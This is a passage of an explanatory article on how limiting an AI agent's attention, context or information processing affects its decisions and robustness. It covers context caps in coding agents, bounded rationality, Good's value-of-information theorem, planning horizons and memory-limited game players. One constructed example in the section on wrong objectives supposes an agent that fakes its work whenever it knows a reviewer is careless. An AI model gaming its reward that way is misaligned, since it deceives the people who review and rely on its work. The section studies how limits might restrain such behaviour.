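# Limits on an AI agent's attention and processing: effects on decisions and robustness

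## What it means to limit an agent's attention or processing

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions, observing the result of each before choosing the next. Its designers can limit its attention or processing by showing it less of its surroundings, letting it keep less of its history, passing less information between its parts, or stopping its reasoning early. They mostly do this to save money, though some also hope to make the agent harder to distract or easier to supervise.

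Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, limited the history available to a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. The agent attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, each a real problem report from a public software project. A task counted as solved if the agent's code change passed tests hidden from it. With its full history available at every step, the agent solved 70.0% of the tasks. The researchers then capped the history at 24,000 tokens (a token is the unit of text a language model processes, often a word or part of one). Whenever the history passed 18,000 tokens, the model had to write a short brief of what still mattered and continue from that alone, a step known as compaction. The agent solved 74.8% of the tasks under this cap and 68.8% under a cap of 16,000 tokens.

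People draw three different conclusions from results like these: that a limit does little harm, that it improves an agent's decisions, and that it makes them more robust, meaning they stay good when conditions get worse. Evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

### How the two kinds of agent work

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one of them to the sequence and repeats. Everything it has to read at one step, including instructions and earlier actions and results, is its context. Inside the network, attention weights settle how much each earlier token influences the next one. In the standard design the network computes a score *s* for each token in the context and turns the scores into weights:

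*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Attention weights are all positive and add up to 1, so even an irrelevant token takes some weight from the others. A useful token with a score of 5 gets 60% of the weight among 99 others with a score of 0, but only 13% among 999. A trained network can counter this by spreading its scores further apart, and it computes many sets of weights in many layers, so this arithmetic alone does not show how much irrelevant tokens harm the results. Longer contexts also cost more money, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Belcak and colleagues found that generating a token on three openly available models cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with room for 256,000 tokens as with room for 16,000.

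On its own, a language model only turns text into text and keeps nothing between calls. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes an agent as a stateless model inside a persistent loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting. The program that runs the loop is called the harness. In the coding experiment, the harness showed the model the task, and the model wrote a single command. The harness ran the command, added it and its output to the context, and called the model again. A model's request to run a program or fetch a document, like this command, is called a tool call. Because the harness decides what goes into the context, a designer can limit a language-model agent there without changing the model.

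A reinforcement-learning agent learns from a numerical reward. At step *t* it receives an observation *o*ₜ, such as a camera image. Its policy π, the rule it uses to choose actions, assigns a probability π(*a* | *o*ₜ) to each action *a*. The agent takes one of these actions, and the environment returns a reward *r*ₜ and the next observation. Training adjusts the policy, usually a neural network, to raise the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Some policies use only the current observation, while others also use a running summary of the past.

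A language model with its harness is also a policy, with the context serving as the observation. For Foster, the important difference is that it can plan a new course of action while it runs, from a goal in plain language, whereas an automated trading system follows strategies that analysts fixed in advance. Removing something from the context may therefore change the whole plan as well as the next action.

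### Where a limit can sit

Designers have five places to put a limit:

- They can restrict what the agent perceives, by cropping or masking a camera image, or by returning only part of a file when the agent opens it.
- They can restrict how much of what the agent perceives reaches its action. The measure here is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. A choice among four directions can reveal at most 2 bits about what the agent saw, and an agent that turns left whatever it sees reveals none. An information bottleneck is a part of a network trained to pass on as little about its input as the task allows.
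- In an agent with several parts, such as separate modules for vision and planning, they can make the parts communicate through a workspace, a small shared store with room for only a few items.
- They can set a context cap, a limit on how many tokens the context may hold, as in the coding experiment.
- They can restrict how long the agent thinks or acts, with a reasoning budget (a maximum number of tokens to spend before it answers) or a maximum number of steps.

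One system often combines several of these limits. When Belcak and colleagues tested their agents on long documents, they stored the documents as files and gave the agents a reading command that returned at most 8,000 characters at a time. This limited the agents' perception to keep the context short.

When the limit applies also matters. Belcak and colleagues imposed theirs only in use, by changing the harness and not the model, so anyone could lift the cap by changing a setting. A bottleneck built into a network during training stays there, but training gives the agent a chance to adapt. *AutoCompact* (2026) describes a model that could shorten its own context by issuing a command but rarely did so before it hit the limit, even when its instructions included rules for doing so. The researchers then trained it on demonstrations of when to compact, what to keep and how to continue afterwards.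 Adaptation may not fully make up for a limit. In *RECAP* (2026), an agent trained to work within 32,000 tokens solved 51.1% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 55.5% for one trained with 128,000, though the gap on BrowseComp-Plus was only one point.

Some limits are built into a system, such as a camera's field of view or a language model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can process in one call (200,000 for Claude Opus 4.5). A context cap is deliberately set below that maximum. It has an effect only if runs reach it, and experimenters may not notice when they don't. *FrogNano* (2026), on training a small coding agent, reports configurations in which the trigger for compaction was above the hard ceiling on context, so runs failed at the ceiling before compaction could start. Even with a valid trigger, compaction took place in 87% of runs with a compaction window of 16,384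 tokens but in only 4% with one of 65,536, so an experiment at the larger size would have barely tested compaction.

An agent can also have less room for input than the stated size of its context window. The system in *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) reserves space for the model's reply and a margin of 512 tokens. With a window of 16,384 tokens and the default reply allowance of 4,096, that leaves 11,776 tokens for everything the model reads.

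### Decision quality and robustness

Decision quality is how well an agent's actions serve the task under normal conditions, measured by reward, accuracy or success rate. Robustness is how well that performance holds up under a specific disturbance, such as noise in the observations, distractors (irrelevant material that can sway the decision), an attack, or distribution shift (a difference between the conditions of training and those of use). An agent that withstands one of these may fail under another, so a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the disturbance.

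Neither measure is enough alone. A weak agent can look robust simply because its score has less room to fall. Suppose agent A succeeds in 60% of cases normally and 55% under noise, while agent B falls from 90% to 80%. A loses 5 points and B loses 10, and A also keeps a larger fraction of its normal score. Comparing only the drops would favour A, but B is better by 30 points in normal conditions and by 25 under noise.

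The same care applies to an agent with and without a limit. These invented success rates show how the three claims come apart:

| Version of the agent | Normal | Under noise | Drop | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 80% | 60% | 20 | (baseline) |
| Limit P | 79% | 59% | 20 | Costs little |
| Limit Q | 85% | 65% | 20 | Better decisions |
| Limit R | 78% | 72% | 6 | More robust, at a small cost |

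Limit R is worth having if noise is frequent enough. If noise affects a fraction *p* of cases, R does better when 78(1 − *p*) + 72*p* > 80(1 − *p*) + 60*p*, that is, when *p* is above 1/7.

By these definitions, the coding result concerns only decision quality, because Belcak and colleagues added no disturbance to the tasks. The result is only suggestive evidence that the limit improved decisions. The gain from 70.0% to 74.8% is 24 tasks out of 500, at the best of the four caps they tried, and the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points if the two runs are treated as independent samples. There is stronger evidence that the limit did little harm to this model's performance, since its score fell by only 1.2 points at the worst of the four caps. This may not be true of other models. Under the 16,000-token cap, the score of one openly available model, Qwen 3 Coder Next, fell from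 53.0% to 3.6%.

A fair test of a limit changes only the limit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a task may fail after compaction for an unrelated reason, such as a tool timeout, so a failed run is weak evidence against the limit until someone has repeated the task with and without it. Success rates can also fail to show changes in how the agent works. In tests with the model Kimi K2.7 under a 16,000-token cap, *CliffCompaction* (2026) found that every method of shortening the history made the agent take more steps. The agent spent almost all of the extra steps re-reading files, and it did less editing and testing.

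### Bounded rationality and Design-World

The idea that a theory of decisions should include the decision-maker's limits is much older than AI agents. In the 1950s the American political scientist and economist Herbert Simon objected to the common assumption in economics that people know every option, foresee every outcome and pick the best. He argued that real people lack the information and computing power to do this, and called the kind of reasoning they can do bounded rationality. His best-known example is satisficing, which means deciding what would be good enough, looking at options one by one, and taking the first that qualifies. A house seller who accepts the first offer above a set price is satisficing. Simon treated the limits as facts of life and asked which procedures work well within them, rather than proposing to tighten them.

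Marilyn Walker, a researcher on dialogue, made the limit adjustable in experiments. In her Design-World simulations of the 1990s, two artificial agents negotiated how to furnish a two-room house. Each had 12 pieces of furniture worth between 10 and 56 points, and each could accept the other's proposals or reject them with a better one. Walker and Rambow describe the limit on attention in *The Role of Cognitive Modeling in Achieving Communicative Intentions*. An agent's memory was a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 places, with a pointer that moved through it at random. The agent stored each new belief at the pointer's current place. To recall something, it searched outward from the pointer up to a fixed radius. A radius of 1 covered seven places, the pointer's own and its six neighbours, while a radius of 16 covered everything the agent knew. The agent could not use beliefs outside the radius in its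 reasoning at that moment. Recent beliefs tended to be near the pointer, and repeated ones were stored in several places, so the agents recalled both more easily.

The score charged the agents for their effort:

performance = value of the plan − (cost per message × messages) − (cost per inference × inferences) − (cost per retrieval × retrievals)

Walker, in *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning*, compared low (3 and 4), middle (6 and 7) and high (11 and 16) settings of the radius, with 200 simulated dialogues for each range. When processing carried no penalty, a larger radius gave better plans. When agents lost a thousandth of a point for each retrieval, those with high settings did only about as well as those with middle settings, because the penalty for searching much more of their memory offset the advantage of their better plans.

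The radius also changed which way of talking worked best. Walker and Rambow had agents remind each other, with every proposal, what the piece of furniture was worth, although both already knew. When retrieval carried no penalty, the reminders hurt performance at radii of 3 to 5. Walker and Rambow attributed this to the reminders pushing facts about other pieces out of reach. When retrieval carried a penalty of a hundredth of a point, the reminders helped at radii of 3 and above because they made a search unnecessary. The finding of harm may be fragile, since Walker and Rambow deducted a point for every message, including reminders, and Walker found no significant effect at any setting when she removed the penalties for both messages and retrieval. The benefit fits the broader conclusion of her *Experimentally Evaluating Communicative Strategies* that ways of talking that seem wasteful between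 perfect reasoners with unlimited attention can be effective between limited ones.

Wide access to memory also caused errors, because Design-World agents never erased a belief. After they had placed the green rug, the old belief that it was still available stayed in memory with the new one. An agent with a large radius was more likely to retrieve enough copies of the old belief to accept it, and its plans then contained steps that nobody could carry out. Stating that the rug was gone helped agents with a large radius but hurt those with a small one, which could no longer retrieve some other options. These errors came from the particular rule Walker's agents used to settle conflicts between stored beliefs. She was unsure whether people err in the same way, though she admitted to often believing that she had eggs at home after using them up the night before. Despite these errors, the agents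 that could reach all of their memory still made the best plans when processing wasn't penalized.

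## When less information can lead to better decisions

A general principle explains why the Design-World agents did best with full access to memory when that access carried no penalty. An agent that reasons perfectly can ignore anything it doesn't need, so extra penalty-free information can't lower its expected result. The British statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967.

Anyone who claims that a limit improves decisions therefore has to point to something imperfect in the agent or its situation. The agent may have learned from too little data, or the cues it relies on may have stopped working. It may also be pursuing the wrong objective or facing an opponent who reacts to what it can know and remember.

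### Good's argument

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof step by step. An agent has to choose one of several acts without knowing which of several hypotheses is true. Write *u*ᵢⱼ for the value of act *j* if hypothesis *i* is true, and P(*H*ᵢ) for the probability the agent gives that hypothesis. If the agent chooses now, it takes the act with the highest expected value:

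choosing now = maxⱼ Σᵢ P(*H*ᵢ) *u*ᵢⱼ

Suppose the agent can first make a free observation with possible results *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on. After seeing the result, it will update its probabilities by Bayes' rule and take the best act given what it saw. Before it looks, the expected value of this plan is:

looking first = Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(*H*ᵢ) P(*E*ₖ | *H*ᵢ) *u*ᵢⱼ

An agent that chooses before observing must use the same act for every possible result, which moves the maximum outside the sum over *k*. Observing first lets the agent pick the best act for each result, so it is at least as good as choosing now. It is strictly better unless a single act is best for every result.

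Suppose an agent faces two equally likely states and chooses between two actions, earning a reward of 1 if its action matches the state and 0 otherwise. If it chooses immediately, its expected reward is 0.5. If it can first run a free test that is right 80% of the time, its expected reward rises to 0.8. A test that is right half the time leaves the expected reward at 0.5, because the agent can ignore the result.

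Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a bettor should prefer a probability based on more facts about a horse to one based on fewer. Torsell traces similar arguments back to Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage. Ayer was asking about evidence the bettor already had, so Good treated consulting one's own records as another observation. He concluded that it is worth using all of them "provided that the cost is negligible". That condition often fails for language models, because they cost more to run when they have more to read.

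*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a blog post on the proof, calls Good's conclusion plainly false as he stated it and examines the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly and then chooses the best act, and that gathering information doesn't change anything the outcome depends on, such as another player's behavior. The guarantee also covers only what the agent expects by its own probabilities and values. If those probabilities are wrong, more information can improve the result the agent expects while worsening the one it gets. More information can also make an agent better at something its designer doesn't want, if their values differ.

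### Putting a price on information

The standard model of a limited agent charges it for the information it uses. The agent chooses its policy to maximise

E[*U*(*s*, *a*)] − (1/β) *I*(*S*; *A*)

where *U*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for action *a* in state *s*, and *I*(*S*; *A*) is the mutual information between state and action. A large β makes information cheap and a small β makes it expensive. Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, give the solution:

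*p*(*a* | *s*) = *p*(*a*) exp(β*U*(*s*, *a*)) / *Z*(*s*)

Here *p*(*a*) is how often the agent takes action *a* across all states, and *Z*(*s*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent starts from its overall habits and shifts towards actions that work well in the current state, more so when β is larger. Since *p*(*a*) and *p*(*a* | *s*) depend on each other, a program finds the solution by guessing *p*(*a*), computing *p*(*a* | *s*), recomputing *p*(*a*) and repeating until the values stop changing.

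In the matching game with two states, both actions are equally common overall, so the agent picks the right one with probability *e*^β / (*e*^β + 1). For β = 2, that is 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%. The agent uses about 0.47 bits of information, which is 1 bit minus the uncertainty about the state that remains once the action is known.

| β | Correct | Information used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 bits |
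| 1 | 73% | 0.16 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 bits |
| 5 | 99% | 0.94 bits |

The first half bit of information raises accuracy by about 38 points, and the second by only 12. A limit on information can therefore reduce accuracy only slightly if the agent makes good use of the information it can process. But the limit never raises the expected reward in this model. In a similar problem, Genewein and Braun found that reward and information fell together as β fell. This agrees with Good's result, since the agent in the model knows the true probabilities and pursues the right reward.

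Some researchers limit how much information a policy can use instead of penalising its use. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) reviews work that treats a policy as a communication channel from states to actions and maximises reward while keeping the mutual information between them, *I*(*S*; *A*), at or below a limit *R*. When *R* is very small, the resulting policies are more random, and as *R* grows they approach the policy that always takes the best action.

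The model shows how a limit on information processing could make an agent more robust. Genewein and Braun gave an agent two equally likely tasks and three actions. The first action earned 1 in the first task and nothing in the second, the second action did the reverse, and the third earned 0.7 in both. When β was high, so that using information carried little penalty, the agent identified the task and took the action that earned 1. Once β fell below about 1.8, it always took the third action, earning 0.7 without using any information about the task.

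Suppose the signal identifying the task is wrong with probability *q* during deployment, which the experiment didn't include. The specialised actions then earn 1 − *q* on average and the compromise still earns 0.7, so the limited agent does better when *q* is above 30%. An ideal agent that knew about the faulty signal would also choose the compromise, so the limit only helps an agent that doesn't know about the fault.

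*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that chooses among three slot machines and is unsure how much each pays on average. Its best guesses are −1, 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. An unlimited agent uses Thompson sampling, which means it draws one possible set of averages at random from its beliefs and picks the machine that would be best if the draw were true. The researchers penalized the agent for the information passing from the draw to the choice, rather than for observations.

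When the penalty on information was low, the agent behaved like an ordinary Thompson sampler and tried all three machines. As the penalty rose from about 0.1 to 10 units per nat (a nat is 1.44 bits), it stopped choosing the worst machine, then the middle one, and finally chose only the best. Ignoring the sampler's random draw raises the expected reward on the next choice, because the draw is only a guess and acting on it can't help right away. The loss comes later, because an agent that never tries the other machines can't find out whether one of them is better.

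When the penalty on information was even higher, the agent chose almost at random, which the theory doesn't predict. Always choosing the same machine passes no information, so the exact solution would stay with the best one however large the penalty. The agent probably chose this way because the algorithm starts from equal probabilities and stops after a fixed number of updates.

### Planning with too little data

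An agent that learns how its environment works from a small sample will get some of it wrong, and those errors affect more of its plan if it plans far ahead. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) examines when such an agent would do better to plan less far ahead. The agent keeps all its data but limits how far ahead it reasons from it.

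Their agents estimated from experience how the environment responds to each action, then planned as if the estimate were exact. The task weighted future rewards by a discount factor γ, as in the definition of reinforcement learning above, but an agent could plan with a smaller factor, *g*. An agent planning with *g* looks about 1/(1 − *g*) steps ahead, which is 100 steps for *g* = 0.99 and 2 steps for *g* = 0.5.

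Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of a small *g* as protection against overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the data that won't recur. Suppose the rewards are known and only the effects of actions are uncertain. When *g* = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so if no rewards tie, the same policy is best regardless of the data about what happens next. As *g* grows, more policies could be best, depending on the effects of actions. With 10 states and 2 actions there are 1,024 policies, and at least 256 of them could be best when *g* is close to 1. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one looks best by chance.

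They also proved a bound on the loss, meaning how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one in the real environment:

loss ≤ (γ − *g*)*R* / [(1 − γ)(1 − *g*)] + [2*R* / (1 − *g*)²] × √[ln(2*SAN*/δ) / 2*n*]

*R* is the largest possible reward, *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, *N* is the number of policies that could be best at *g*, and *n* is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, which vanishes when *g* = γ. The second comes from errors in the estimate, and it grows with *g* and shrinks with more data. Together they suggest that an intermediate *g* is best and that the best value rises as data accumulate.

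The bound is too loose to determine which value to use. With γ = 0.99, *g* = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the first term alone is 90, although no policy could earn more than 100. The experiments are better evidence. In one, Jiang and colleagues scored each policy in both the agent's estimated environment and the real one. As the horizon lengthened, the policies always scored better in the estimated environment, but in the real one their scores improved at first and then got worse.

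They then generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, set γ to 0.99 and gave the agents between 5 and 50 short runs of experience. On average, the best planning factor was well below 0.99 for every amount of data, and it rose as the data increased. No fixed factor was best for every amount, because small factors did badly with plenty of data and large ones did badly with little. The researchers also chose the factor by cross-validation, building the estimate from part of the data and testing the policy against the rest. In these small problems, this did nearly as well as the best fixed factor at each data size.

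The same pattern appeared when the agent had an accurate model but too little computing time to use it fully. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, a planning method that simulates many possible futures from the current situation, on a benchmark called RockSample. The agent always earned the most reward when it looked an intermediate number of steps ahead. The best number of steps increased as they raised the number of simulations from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

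This benefit disappears when the model is accurate and the planner can compute the best plan exactly. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari treat a short horizon with an accurate model as a way to save computation at the risk of worse plans. A single horizon may also be too crude if the model is good for some states and poor for others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that learns how large its model's errors are around each state and shortens its horizon where they are larger. It learned good policies more efficiently than the agents it was compared with, including some that used no model.

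These results don't contradict Good, because the agents treated an uncertain estimate as exact, which his ideal agent would never do. An agent that weighed every environment consistent with its data by its probability would allow for errors in the estimate. That usually requires far too much computation, and shortening the horizon is a partial substitute that takes little.

### When cues stop working

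Plenty of training data doesn't help if conditions change afterwards. In a constructed example, an agent must choose between two equally likely answers using three cues, each of which points to one of them. The cues err independently given the right answer. The first is right 90% of the time both in training and in use. The other two are right 80% of the time in training but only 50% in use, which is no better than guessing.

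With the training accuracies, the best way to combine the three cues is a majority vote. The vote is right if the first cue is right and at least one of the others is, or if the first is wrong and both others are right:

0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 92.8%

In use, the same rule is right 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time. An agent limited to its best single cue is right 90% of the time in both training and use. The limit lowers accuracy by 2.8 percentage points under normal conditions and raises it by 20 when the other cues fail, so it is worthwhile if the failure affects more than about 12% of cases.

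In the reverse case, the cue that is most accurate in training fails. Its accuracy falls from 90% in training to 50% in use, while the other two cues stay at 80%. The training data look the same as in the earlier case, with one cue at 90% and two at 80%, so the agent with one cue keeps the one that will fail.

| What happens in use | Rule | Training | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two 80% cues fail | All three cues | 92.8% | 70% |
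| The two 80% cues fail | Best single cue | 90% | 90% |
| The 90% cue fails | All three cues | 92.8% | 80% |
| The 90% cue fails | Best single cue | 90% | 50% |

When the 90% cue fails, the vote does as well as any rule could. Two independent cues that are each 80% accurate can't give more than 80% accuracy together, because the agent has to guess when they disagree. The limited agent does no better than chance without the 90% cue, and it was slightly worse in training, so it does worse than the vote however often the cue fails.

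A limit tuned on training data keeps the cues that were most useful in that data. This makes the agent more robust only if those cues are also the most stable ones, and more data from the same conditions can't show whether they are. A designer needs some other reason to trust a cue, such as data from several settings or an understanding of what causes what. Trained agents with an information limit have the same problem.

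### When the objective is wrong

More information makes an agent better at pursuing its objective, even if its designer specified the wrong one. In another constructed example, an agent earns a reward of 1 whenever a reviewer approves its work. Reviewers approve honest work 80% of the time. Half of the reviewers are careless and always approve faked work, and the other half are careful and never approve it. To the designer, honest work is worth 0.8 on average and faked work is worth nothing.

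If the agent doesn't know whether its reviewer is careful or careless, it expects a reward of 0.8 from honest work and 0.5 from faking, so it works honestly. If it does know, it fakes the work for careless reviewers and works honestly for careful ones. Its expected reward rises from 0.8 to 0.9, as Good's argument requires, but the value to the designer falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

A penalty on information can prevent this. At β = 2, the penalty for finding out about the reviewer exceeds the gain to the agent, so the best policy is to work honestly every time. But the penalty applies to all information, and the same β causes 12% errors in the matching game, where the objective was right and the information useful. If the designer knows which piece of information enables the cheating, hiding that piece alone would do less damage. An example like this can't show whether limits restrain trained systems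 with faulty objectives.

### Opponents and limited memory

A limit can help an agent by changing how other players behave. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Defecting then earns a player one more point than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

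If they play 100 rounds and both know it, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, because a defection can't be punished afterwards. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In every equilibrium of this game, both players defect in every round and end up with 100 points each, whereas they would get 300 each if both always cooperated.

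In repeated games, economists model a player's limited memory with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies an action, and the machine moves to its next state depending on what the other player just did. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, needs only two states.

Cooperating in every round against tit-for-tat earns 300 points. With these payoffs, the only way to earn more is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 301. A machine needs 100 states to count the rounds and do this. With fewer, it must return to an earlier state while both players are still cooperating, and from then on it repeats the same moves and never defects. So if both players have between 2 and 99 states, both playing tit-for-tat is an equilibrium, and they cooperate to the end.

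Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) goes further and allows players enough memory to count the rounds. His later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, gives the exact statement. For any whole number *k*, if the number of rounds *T* is large enough and both players have between *T*^(1/*k*) and *T*^*k* states, there is an equilibrium with payoffs within 1/*k* of full cooperation. For *k* = 2, each player can have anywhere from the square root of *T* to *T* squared states.

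One way to build such an equilibrium is to fill the players' memories. Each player begins with a long random sequence of moves, which the other must memorize and later prove it remembers. In between, they cooperate, and if either departs from the plan, the other defects for the rest of the game. A player that used its memory to count the rounds would have too little left to remember the sequence, and so would fail to prove that it did.

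Neyman shows that once every player's number of states is exponential in the number of rounds, the equilibria are the same as for players with unlimited memory, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players always defect. For cooperation to remain possible, only the player with less memory needs a number of states that grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds.

The memory limit helps because both players know that neither can defect at the end. It doesn't improve a player's own choices against a given opponent. In the example with 100 rounds, a player who secretly acquired a hundredth state could defect at the end and gain a point. If both acquired enough memory to escape the limit, each player's score would fall from 300 points to 100. Good's argument doesn't apply here because the other player's behaviour depends on what each can remember.

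The effect of a limit also depends on how it works. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) studied players who had no fixed cap but preferred a machine with fewer states whenever the payoff was the same. He proved that cooperation can't then be the outcome. A player needs spare states to punish a defection, but these go unused while everyone cooperates. Each player would rather drop them, and then nothing deters the other from defecting. This result depends on the details of the model. In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2014) found that the full range of payoffs returns in infinitely repeated games if using more memory reduces a player's payoff and players can choose their machines at random.

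Having much less memory than an opponent with opposed interests can be disastrous. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins a point if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who chooses at random breaks even on average. But a machine with *n* states and no source of randomness while it plays will eventually repeat itself against an opponent whose play follows a repeating pattern. Neyman shows that an opponent whose number of states grows faster than 2^*n* can guess until it finds the machine's pattern, and comes close to winning every round as *n* grows. If the opponent's number of states grows less than exponentially in *n*, it gains almost nothing in the long run.

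### Limited capacity in human judgment

Psychologists have debated whether people's small working memory is an advantage. Yaakov Kareev and colleagues argued in 1997 that it helps people notice correlations. Someone who can keep about seven observations in mind will judge a correlation from a sample of roughly that size. When two quantities really are correlated, more than half of such samples show a stronger correlation than the true one. If the true correlation is 0.5 and both quantities follow a normal distribution, about 53% of samples of seven show a correlation above 0.5. A person with a small working memory would then often see a real correlation as stronger than it is, and so notice it sooner.

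Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson replied in 2005 that the argument leaves out false alarms. Small samples also show strong correlations between unrelated quantities. Someone who reports a relationship whenever the sample correlation is above 0.5 will raise a false alarm about 13% of the time with seven observations of unrelated quantities, but only about 0.25% of the time with 30. The chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 falls only from 53% to 52%.

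A person with 30 observations who accepted 13% false alarms could lower the threshold to about 0.21 and detect the true correlation about 96% of the time. The small sample therefore helps only someone who keeps the wrong threshold. Good's argument applies again, because anyone with 30 observations could discard 23 of them but has no reason to.

Economists have recently examined how limited capacity pushes judgments in a particular direction. In *Getting the Picture*, Akerlof, Holden and Li (2026) consider a person who knows every relevant fact but can combine only a few at once. In their example, Mr. Green can sell an asset now or in a year, for a taxable gain of $400,000 either way. His other income is $100,000 this year and will be $200,000 next year. The ordinary tax is 30% of his other income plus 15% of the gain. The minimum tax is 25% of the amount by which his other income and the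 gain together exceed $100,000. Each year he pays whichever tax is larger. Over the two years, he would pay $160,000 in tax if he sold now and $155,000 if he waited.

Mr. Green needs ten facts to work out this year's tax if he sells now. If he can combine only five at a time, he can still do it in four steps by keeping each intermediate result and dropping the facts behind it. With the right extra concepts, such as the amount subject to the minimum tax, he needs to combine only three at a time but takes seven steps. As long as he accepts only what follows with certainty, the limit slows him down or stops him from reaching a conclusion, but it doesn't lead him to a false one.

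The bias appears when he accepts a conclusion that merely fits the facts he has in mind. He might notice that the gain is taxed at 15% in either year, decide that the timing doesn't matter and sell now, which costs him $5,000. Akerlof and colleagues argue that such mistakes predictably favour options whose advantages rest on a few facts people can hold in mind together over options whose advantages are spread across many. They contrast this with an earlier model by Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber, in which harder problems make judgments noisier and pull people towards a default answer.

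Averaging many decisions doesn't remove an error that always goes in the same direction, and other people can exploit such an error. In Akerlof and colleagues' model, a person tends to keep their first interpretation of ambiguous facts, so someone who supplies a simple story early can influence what that person concludes from evidence both of them can see.

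## Limiting what a trained agent sees and uses

Researchers can test whether a limit makes an agent more robust by training the agent with the limit built into its policy, then changing the environment without training it further. They have mostly tried two kinds of limit. A hard limit lets the policy use only a fixed number of pieces of its input. The information penalty described earlier is more flexible, since the agent can still use a lot of information where the reward outweighs the penalty.

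The experiments described here date from 2019 to 2021 and used small networks, mostly in games and simulators. They are good evidence of how the limits work but weak evidence about current robot policies, many of which start from large vision-language models trained on far more varied images.

### Choosing ten patches of an image

In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) applied a hard limit to agents that play two video games. In CarRacing, the agent drives a car round a track. It loses 0.1 points per step and earns an equal share of 1,000 points for each track tile it reaches. In DoomTakeCover, the agent dodges fireballs by moving left or right and earns a point for each step it survives, up to 2,100. By convention, an agent has solved CarRacing if it averages more than 900 points over 100 episodes, and DoomTakeCover if it averages more than 750 over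 the same number.

For every frame, the agent goes through four steps:

1. It shrinks the image to 96 × 96 pixels and cuts it into overlapping squares of 7 × 7 pixels, starting a new one every 4 pixels. This gives 23 rows of 23 patches, or 529 in all. Each patch consists of 147 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel.
2. Two small learned matrices turn each patch into two lists of four numbers, a key and a query. The agent compares every key with every query and turns the resulting scores into attention weights, as a language model does with tokens. Each patch in effect has one vote to divide among all 529.
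3. The agent adds up the votes for each patch and keeps the ten patches with the most.
4. It passes the positions of those ten patches, and nothing else, to a controller. This is a recurrent network (one that carries some memory from frame to frame) with 16 units, which chooses the action.

The controller therefore receives 20 numbers per frame and never gets the contents of a patch. Colours and shapes affect the action only through the vote.

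The agent has 3,667 parameters, 1,184 for the voting and 2,483 for the controller. Two conventional agents that Tang and colleagues used for comparison have 445,955 and 4.7 million. Because keeping the top ten is an all-or-nothing step, they could not train the agent with the usual gradient-based method, so they used an evolutionary algorithm. Each round, the algorithm scores 256 variants of the parameters by playing the game, then draws new variants from around the higher-scoring ones.

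The agent averaged 914 points in CarRacing and 1,125 in DoomTakeCover, slightly above the best earlier scores in the comparison (906 and 1,092). In CarRacing, the patches with the most votes contained the red and white markers at the turns, while patches with almost no votes were mostly featureless. In DoomTakeCover, the agent selected the fireballs, but it also kept selecting a portrait in the status panel at the bottom of the screen. Tang and colleagues suspect that it used the portrait as a fixed point for judging how far away the fireballs were.

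### Changing the scenery

Tang and colleagues then changed parts of each game that have no bearing on the task and tested the agents without retraining them. In CarRacing, they shifted the colours of the road and grass at random, put black bars down both sides of the screen, or added a red blob at a fixed position relative to the car. They compared their agent with three others, none of which had a limit on the number of patches:

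- The world model first learns to compress images so that it can reconstruct them, and then trains a controller on the compressed version.
- The evolved agent uses the same kind of network as the world model, but an evolutionary algorithm trains all of it for the game score.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains its network by gradients.

| CarRacing agent | Original | New colours | Side bars | Red blob |
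|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten patches | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |
| World model | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |
| Evolved agent | 859 | 442 | 675 | 833 |
| PPO | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |

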